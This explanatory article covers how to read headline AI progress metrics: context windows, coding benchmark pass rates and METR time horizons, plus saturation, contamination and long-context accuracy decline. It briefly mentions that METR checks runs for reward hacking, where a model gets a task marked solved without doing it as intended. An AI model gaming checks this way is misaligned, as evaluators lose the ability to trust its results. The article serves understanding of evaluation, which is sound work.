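# How to interpret headline progress metrics for frontier AI models: context length, coding benchmarks and task time horizons

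## What the three headline numbers are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers, journalists and forecasters usually quote three figures to show how fast these models are improving. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Its pass rate on a coding benchmark is the share of a fixed set of programming tasks that it solves. Its time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. The three figures have different units and come from different kinds of evidence.

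*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it launched in November 2026, has a long table of benchmark results but gives neither a context window nor a time horizon. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, it scored 69.9%, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic adds that the model "sets a new bar in coding" and "takes on ambiguous problems for days". The scores support ranking Fable 5.2 first of the three on these tasks. Readers will probably also conclude that it is about half as good again as Fable 5.1 and can do several days' worth of work alone, but the page supports neither conclusion. "For days" describes running time, which is a different quantity from a time horizon.

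Coverage of other launches leads with other numbers. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, about a June 2026 release, lists a context window of 1 million tokens alongside the pass rates. For GPT-6 Astra, the headline number was a time horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeated a press report that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That claim comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had already made a bigger claim at Astra's launch in September, when he called the model a "generational leap" that people might eventually see as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome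 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### A limit, a proportion and a level of difficulty

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 1,000-word article is roughly 1,300 tokens. The context window, which the developer states, is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5's window of 1 million tokens holds about 750,000 English words. A context window is a design limit, so a model that overlooked half of its input could have the same one as a model that used every line.

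A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and it passes if its changed code passes all the hidden tests. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed. DataNorth gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, or 475 of the 500 problems. A pass rate is meaningful only in relation to the particular tasks in the benchmark. The same model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond.

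These scores measure the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and keeps it working step by step. On most current coding benchmarks, the model works as an agent, which means it uses tools and reacts to the results. For example, it opens a file, runs the program, reads the error message and tries something else. Programmers use scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day, and METR chooses among these and others when it sets up a test.

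To calculate time horizons, METR measures a task's difficulty by its human completion time, which is how long a skilled person needs to do it. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein gives several examples. Picking out which of a few files probably contains a password takes seconds. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes to write a short script that processes a small data table. A machine-learning engineer needs around eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled.

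*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success probability against human completion time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which presented the task set TH1.1, reported a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task of this kind that would take a skilled person five hours and twenty minutes, even if METR never tested it on a task of exactly that length.

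The "even chance" is also an average over tasks with quite different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

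Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes someone who already knows how to do it. Rein favors human time because an ordinary benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, so it is useful for only a couple of years, and comparing it with its replacement is guesswork. Human time puts seconds-long and day-long tasks on one scale. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same few minutes for people who know how, yet most people would call the equation harder. Rein accepted this. The measure deliberately leaves out how rare the expertise is. He hopes that what remains is closer to the number of steps a task requires, since models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions when they still failed at fairly ordinary errands, but he called this more speculative.

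### What a doubling means

When a context window doubles from 500,000 tokens to 1 million, the model can accept twice as much text, but context length doesn't measure how well the model handles that text.

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model that passes more than half the tasks can never double its score. The size of an improvement also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, successes rose by about 52% on FrontierCode 2.0 and about 24% on FrontierSWE v2, which makes FrontierCode look like the bigger advance. But failures fell by about 25% on FrontierCode and about 31% on FrontierSWE, which makes FrontierSWE look like the bigger one. Both ways of counting are valid, so "half as good again" does not follow from Anthropic's table.

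A time horizon has no such ceiling, and it is measured in a real unit, human working time. If a model's horizon goes from two hours to four, the tasks it has an even chance of completing take people twice as long as before. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) cited METR's doubling time of about seven months and said that AI "is getting twice as good" at that rate. METR's data cannot support that claim, because there is no unit for how good an AI is.

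*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measuring how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up, requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Benchmark scores at best rank models. A higher score is some evidence that a model is better at the skill being tested, but a small gain in score may accompany a large gain in capability, or the reverse. This is why the three numbers can seem to show different rates of progress. A model family's score on an old benchmark might rise only from 90% to 95% while its time horizon doubles, without any contradiction between the two results.

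### A time horizon is not a running time

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people. The most common mistake is to read "a five-hour horizon" as meaning that the model can work by itself for five hours, or that it needs five hours for the job. METR explicitly rejects the first reading. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

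A long running time can also be mistaken for a long time horizon. When Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 can work "for days", it is reporting how long the agent keeps going, which it can do on work that is not difficult in METR's sense. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. Solving them all still counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the problems up and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily split, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subagents (agents working under a lead agent). That is impressive, but it is compatible with a time horizon of almost any length.

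Faisal's headline about "a week's worth of human work" correctly refers to human working time, but it omits the 50% chance of success and the kind of work involved. METR's TH1.1 tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who is new to the project, and someone who knows the code well would often be quicker. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart online often imply or state that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means jobs can be automated.

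### Saturation, contamination, uncertainty and validity

Readers who understand the definitions still need four more terms, each for a way that a correctly calculated number can be misleading.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so later models can gain at most five points. Some of those points may be impossible to earn without cheating, since most benchmarks contain a few faulty tasks. Rein calls the resulting limit a "noise ceiling". Time horizons have no theoretical upper bound, but they also saturate because the task set runs out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as "now nearly saturated" within weeks of its release.

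One symptom of that is a wide confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. METR calculates its intervals by re-estimating the horizon on many random redraws of its tasks and runs. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 literally, because the set has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses than measurements. The two intervals overlap between about five and twelve hours, so it is shaky to say that Opus 4.6 has "more than twice the horizon". The overlap doesn't mean the models are equal, though, since METR ran them on largely the same tasks. METR later marked everything above 16 hours on TH1.1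 as unreliable, and the November 2026 task set, TH2, adds much longer tasks.

Contamination means that a test's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the task description and of the original programmers' fix, including line numbers. Passing that task is therefore weak evidence of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores partly because of contamination.

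Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A test can be new, uncontaminated and precise and still lack it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the people who set them knew what good work looked like. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar criticism of time horizons. Naam compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their companies, and found that the chart-based horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam inferred these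 horizons from index scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios warrant some caution.

METR has started to test the same gap by including tasks that call for judgment in its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

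### Who produces the numbers

Developers set and publish the context windows of their models. For pass rates, benchmark authors usually write the tasks and marking rules, and developers often run the tests themselves, on their own models and sometimes on their rivals'. Test conditions can differ within a single table. Anthropic's table shows each model at its highest available effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer, "unless otherwise noted", but the FrontierCode score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is marked "medium effort". On one cybersecurity benchmark in the table, each company's models faced different tasks, so the scores are hardly comparable. Anthropic ran the robotics test internally.

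The roles overlap. OpenAI sells models and also created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 earlier problems. It later published the audit that discredited the benchmark. Epoch AI evaluates other organizations' models and writes its own benchmarks.

Time horizons come mainly from METR. For each model, its staff pick a scaffold, run every task six times and check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the model gets a task marked as solved without doing it as intended. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the strongest models. In May 2026, METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

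An outside evaluator still depends on developers for early access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, before its release, using access and some information that Anthropic supplied. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

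## How the size of a context window is set

A developer sets the size of a context window by choosing the model's design, its training texts, and how much memory to give each user. The basic design of a language model imposes no maximum length. But the memory and computation needed rise quickly as inputs get longer, and models tend to do badly at lengths they weren't trained on.

### Reading a long input

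Almost all current models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information between tokens. The layer computes three new lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In "The parcel reached the office, but nobody opened it", a close match between the query of "it" and the key of "parcel" gives "parcel" a large weight, which adds information about the parcel to the model's representation of "it". Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

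Attention alone does not account for word order. Most models therefore add a position encoding, usually a rotary one, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are. Rotary encoding is still standard. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from November, describes it as part of an established architecture.

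Models generate one token at a time, and each new token depends on the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token.

### The cost of a million tokens

A context of 1 million tokens is 8 times as long as one of 125,000. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. In each attention head, it rises 64-fold, from about 7.8 billion to about 500 billion. Total computation rises by less, because much of a model's other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Still, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, identifies attention as the main computing bottleneck at extreme lengths.

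The memory cost is easier to work out:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. There are usually fewer key-value heads than query heads, because several query heads can share one set of keys and values. A large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. It therefore needs 41 GB for 125,000 tokens and about 330 GB for a million. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 GB of memory, so a single user's million-token conversation would fill more than two of them, not counting the memory needed for the model itself.

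### How developers lengthen a window

A model trained only on 4,000-token texts has had no training on the rotary encoding's angles for position 30,000. One way to address this is to rescale the encoding. Dividing every position by 8 fits 32,000 tokens into the range of angles used in training. Neighboring tokens then differ by only an eighth of the usual angle, which makes their exact order harder for the model to detect. Developers usually train the model further on long texts so that it adjusts.

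Training on long sequences is expensive for the same reason that long inputs are, and it requires enough long documents. DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million. It deliberately collected long material such as scientific papers and technical reports. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs no rescaling because it has no position encoding, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Its information about token order comes from layers that process the tokens in sequence.

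None of this reduces the computing resources that full attention needs, so developers also change the attention itself. In sliding-window attention, a layer compares each token only with the most recent ones, 128 of them in DeepSeek-V4. The sliding-window cache stops growing after 128 tokens, but the layer has no direct access to anything earlier. Google's Gemma 4 therefore mixes such layers with global ones that cover the whole text, according to *Primers • Gemma 4*.

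Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but reads only a selection. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 compress every 4 tokens into one cache entry. A small component that needs little compute then scores the entries, and in the larger of the two V4 models the layer reads the 1,024 with the highest scores. At a million tokens, that is about 0.4% of the 250,000 entries. Other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of the roughly 7,800 entries. The selective layers miss whatever the scoring ranks too low, while the heavily compressed ones lose detail. Together, these methods reduce the cache at a million tokens to about 2% of what a conventional design with 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128 would need. For the larger V4 model, which has 61 layers, that is roughly 5 GB instead of 250 GB.

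DeepSeek's next model goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them less precisely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole text, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model would need 437 times as much, or about 389 GB. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation for each new token by only a quarter. V4.1-Flash also outperforms its predecessor, V4-Flash, but it is a much larger model trained on more data, so this doesn't show that the compression does not reduce performance.

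Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory, called the state, which the layer updates with each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how this works in Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version. The layer looks up what the state holds for the new token's key, compares that with the new value and writes in the difference, while older information gradually decays. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is. But a fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of an ever longer text, so developers keep some layers of full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3, and reports a median full-attention share of about one quarter across seven models from 2026. The cache in the full-attention layers still grows with every token, so the total cache in these hybrid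 models grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer.

### From 2,048 tokens to a million

The table's figures for current models come from the developers' documentation: Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), DeepSeek's report and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google's notes give the figure for a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon. AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor of browser extensions, lists the same window size for the rest of the Gemini 4 range.

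| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,000,000 |
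| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 1,048,576 |

Between GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the longest context windows grew almost 500-fold, doubling about every five months. Since then, the windows of flagship models have hardly changed. Google opened a 2-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to developers in June 2024 but went back to 1 million for later generations. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) points out that Google advertised 2 million as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then stayed at 1 million. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is the exception, with a 10-million-token window. Meta trained it on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the design to generalize to longer ones, so most of the window lies beyond the lengths it was trained on.

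More models have come to offer a context window of a million tokens since 2024. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* listed it as a special option for Claude Sonnet 4. All four current Claude models have it, including Haiku 5.5, the cheapest. In December 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* presented 400,000 tokens as a selling point. By summer 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed 1,050,000 for GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6.

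The other two headline metrics have moved faster than context length. At METR's doubling time of about seven months, time horizons would have grown roughly 26-fold in the 33 months between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon. The longest advertised context window grew only tenfold over the same period, even counting Llama 4 Scout, and all of that growth came before May 2025. Pass rates are harder to compare, but on SWE-bench Verified they rose from about a third for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

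Work on long inputs has continued even where advertised windows have not grown. The fall in DeepSeek's cache size, for example, is a large technical advance that did not change the advertised window. There may also be little demand for longer windows, partly because agents can summarize old material and continue. In Moonshot AI's tests on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when the model used its full million-token window. The extra context did not improve the score, though this is only one benchmark.

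### What the advertised size guarantees

An advertised window of a million tokens means that the service accepts an input of about that length. The figure does not show how accurately the model uses that input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that the evidence for Kimi K3 at a million tokens consists of benchmark scores, with no measurements of how its attention behaves at that length.

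A model may accept less text than its advertised context window suggests. The window usually has to hold the output as well as the input. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens allows at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, so a text of one million tokens would be too long. Products can also offer a smaller window than the model allows. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Fable 5 has 500,000 tokens in the chat app, half of what developers get. AI Toolbox reports that users without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens in Google's Gemini app. Services also don't always behave as documented. In *Token Limit Exceeded Error (400 INVALID_ARGUMENT)* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 2.5 user reports that the service rejected an input of 202,188 tokens for exceeding a limit of 131,072, although the documented limit was 1,048,576.

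The same number of tokens can also hold different amounts of text, because developers split text into tokens differently. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words for the company's current models and about 750,000 under its earlier method. A Claude model that switched to the new method with its window unchanged would therefore hold about a quarter fewer words.

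The limit on the length of a single reply is much lower than the context window, so a model that can read ten novels at once may not be able to write one long novel in a single reply. Reply limits have risen, though. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* accepts 1,048,576 tokens and by default writes at most 8,192. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* has the same input limit but can write up to 65,536 tokens, eight times as many. The current Claude models can write up to 128,000.

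Price is another factor. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so filling the window once costs about $8. An agent sends its context again at every step, so a hundred steps with a nearly full window would cost almost $800. In practice the bill is much lower, because the provider can store the key-value cache for text it has already processed and charge less for reusing it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, which would bring the hundred steps down to about $20 if all the text were cached. OpenAI's *Compare models* now lists $8 for input and $0.40 for cached input for its most capable model. Moonshot charges $3 and $0.30 for Kimi K3, and says that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache.

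Some providers also charge a higher rate for long inputs. With GPT-6 Astra, going above 272,000 input tokens, about a quarter of the context window, doubles the input price and raises the output price by half.

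## How much of its context a model can use

Models tend to answer less accurately as their input gets longer, even when it fits easily into the context window. The size of the drop depends on the task. By 2024, many models could find a single odd sentence in a long document almost every time. But one of the strongest models of June 2026 still lost about a fifth of the marks when it had to follow a chain of links through a million tokens.

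### From one hidden sentence to real documents

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, such as a collection of essays, and then asks the model about that sentence. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" The model passes if it answers "Yuki". The question repeats most of the needle, and attention easily matches a word with earlier copies of the same word, so the model can ignore the rest of the text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

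*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the search harder, with 13 automatically generated tasks. Eight are variants of the needle test in which each needle gives a "magic number" for a keyword. The harder variants add decoy needles with other keywords, or ask for several numbers at once. In variable tracing, the text contains scattered lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", and the model has to name every variable that equals 12345. Two tasks ask for the most common words in a long list, and two place the paragraph that answers a question among random paragraphs. The score is the share of the expected words or numbers that appear in the answer.

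Yi-34B, one of the models tested in RULER, was almost perfect at finding a single needle. Its accuracy at 256,000 tokens, somewhat beyond its official window, fell by about 40 points when the haystack consisted entirely of decoys. Asking for eight numbers instead of one lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. Some errors had little to do with searching. When asked for the most common words in a list, a Mistral model sometimes replied with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English, without counting the words in the list.

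NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is the sentence about Yuki, but the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden and use that fact while searching the text. A model that only matched words would always answer the first question about Yuki correctly but could only guess at this one.

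*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results on both kinds of test for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on a RULER question-answering task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. NoLiMa was harder for the model at both lengths, and the longer context also cut its NoLiMa score by over half, compared with about a tenth for RULER.

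OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. In a long conversation, the user makes almost the same request several times, for example eight requests for a poem about an opera house. The model must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the fifth poem. A search for matching words would find all eight poems, so the model must also keep track of their order. Versions of the test have two, four or eight of these similar passages, which are also called needles. OpenAI scores how closely the reply matches the original text, so a nearly correct copy earns most of the credit. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 26 models, counts only exact matches, so the same replies can get different MRCR scores.

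In GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the input is a long list of links between points with random names. Some questions ask which points are a given number of steps from a starting point, and others ask only for a point's "parents", meaning the points that link directly to it. The F1 score combines the share of listed points that are correct with the share of correct points that the model listed. Multi-step questions are hard because one missed link can make every later step wrong. A longer input also means a larger network, so a falling score reflects both the extra length and a harder problem.

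LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about real material, including documents, long dialogues, code repositories and structured data, with texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Huang and colleagues average LongBench v2 scores with those from a smaller test of analysis across several documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 73.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 72.5%. These tests are closer to what people use long contexts for, but they don't show how length alone affects accuracy, because lengthening a real document also changes the task.

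Scores on artificial tests only roughly predict scores on more realistic ones. In Huang and colleagues' results for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on artificial tasks and 12th on realistic ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on artificial tasks and 6th on realistic ones. Scores for understanding code were almost uncorrelated with MRCR scores (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

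### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it still reaches a stated accuracy on a stated test. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. They set the bar at 85.6%, which is what Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4, which had an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, got these average scores:

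| Input length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's RULER score | 96.6% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |

With a threshold score of 85.6%, GPT-4's effective context length was 64,000 tokens, half of the advertised window. It would be 16,000 tokens with a threshold of 95%, 32,000 with 90%, and the full 128,000 with 80%. Any claim that a model can use only half its advertised context therefore depends on the choice of threshold, even when the threshold isn't mentioned.

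A threshold can also rank a model that declines steeply above one that is mediocre throughout. LWM, an open model with a window of a million tokens, scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens, so under RULER's rule it had no effective context even at that length. But its score fell only 17 points by 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2 72B's fell 43 points from 96.9%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4% at 128,000 tokens, the longest input in the test, so its effective length was "more than 128,000". AI21, which sells competing models, reported in *Jamba-1.5* (2024) that it could not reproduce Gemini's results because the model often refused to answer. AI21 suspected a later update was responsible.

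RULER scores are now mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues left RULER's word-counting tasks out of their 2026 comparison because the best models already scored near the maximum on them.

The choice of test can matter even more than the threshold. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models reach 80% accuracy, averaged over two tests: MRCR with two needles, and Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. The estimate was about 877,000 tokens for Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has an advertised window of 10 million. But on MRCR with eight needles, the same Gemini model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

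These estimates are also noisy. Epoch AI fits a straight line to each model's accuracy against the logarithm of input length and finds where the line crosses 80%. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so any estimate above that is partly extrapolation. Estimates for two Gemini 2.5 Pro entries with the same version date, March 25, differ ninefold, at about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens.

### Where and why accuracy falls

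*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the position of evidence in the input a research topic. Each model received a question and a set of short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and the position of that passage varied. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right passage was first, 63% when it was last, and 54% when it was in the middle. It got 56% with no passages at all, so it did slightly worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages, even though the whole input was only about 4,000 tokens long.

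Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is probably the best-known study of how models perform worse as their input gets longer. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that models can read less, so it has a commercial interest in finding that long inputs work badly. But it published its code, and the study is carefully designed. Tests that simply use longer documents usually make the task harder as well, whereas Chroma kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models with eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

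Accuracy fell with length, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the needle's. Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a professor and from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with length. Oddly, all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled than when they were in their original order, and Chroma does not explain why.

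In a more realistic experiment, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version, including those that reasoned at length before answering. The gap was widest for the Claude models, partly because they often declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give two dates that were there. When distractors were present, the GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers, which for some uses are more harmful than refusals.

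Chroma did not find the position effect from *Lost in the Middle* in its needle test, where accuracy was about the same at all 11 positions. But when models had to copy a long run of identical words with one different word in it, they placed the different word most accurately if it came near the beginning. The middle of a text therefore seems to be a weak spot only for some tasks and models.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that models' failure to find the relevant text cannot fully explain these results. The study padded mathematics, coding and question-answering problems with irrelevant material. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance dropped by between 13.9% and 85%. It also dropped when the padding was blank space, and when the researchers masked the padding so that the models could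 not attend to it. Masked padding can still affect the positions that the model assigns to the relevant text, which suggests that position encoding is part of the problem.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* gives this some support. Its method, which adjusts the rotary encoding to each question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. But the gain at 4,000 tokens was larger, from 36.7% to 56.5%, so the method does more than offset the effect of length. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the errors mainly to the search for evidence. It made models cite the needle behind each answer, which helps distinguish failures to find the evidence from failures to use it. The two papers' conclusions are compatible if models lose accuracy at both steps, in proportions that vary with the task.

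Several papers from 2026 found the decline in other models and settings. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and three large Llama models lost more than 25. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

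*LOCA-bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which fill their context with the results of their own actions. Most models completed over 70% of the tasks when the description of their working environment was 8,000 tokens long. Accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew, and at the longer lengths the leading models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

Some models decline more than others. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on long conversations about building web pages, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled these conversations fairly well, while Claude Sonnet 4 did better when the software cut its context to 10,000 tokens.

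*UNREAL* (2026) supports Chroma's finding about distractors. The correct passage was always in the input, but accuracy fell more when a search had selected the other passages as relevant than when they were random. On another set of tests, giving the model a selection of passages worked better than giving it everything.

### The latest scores

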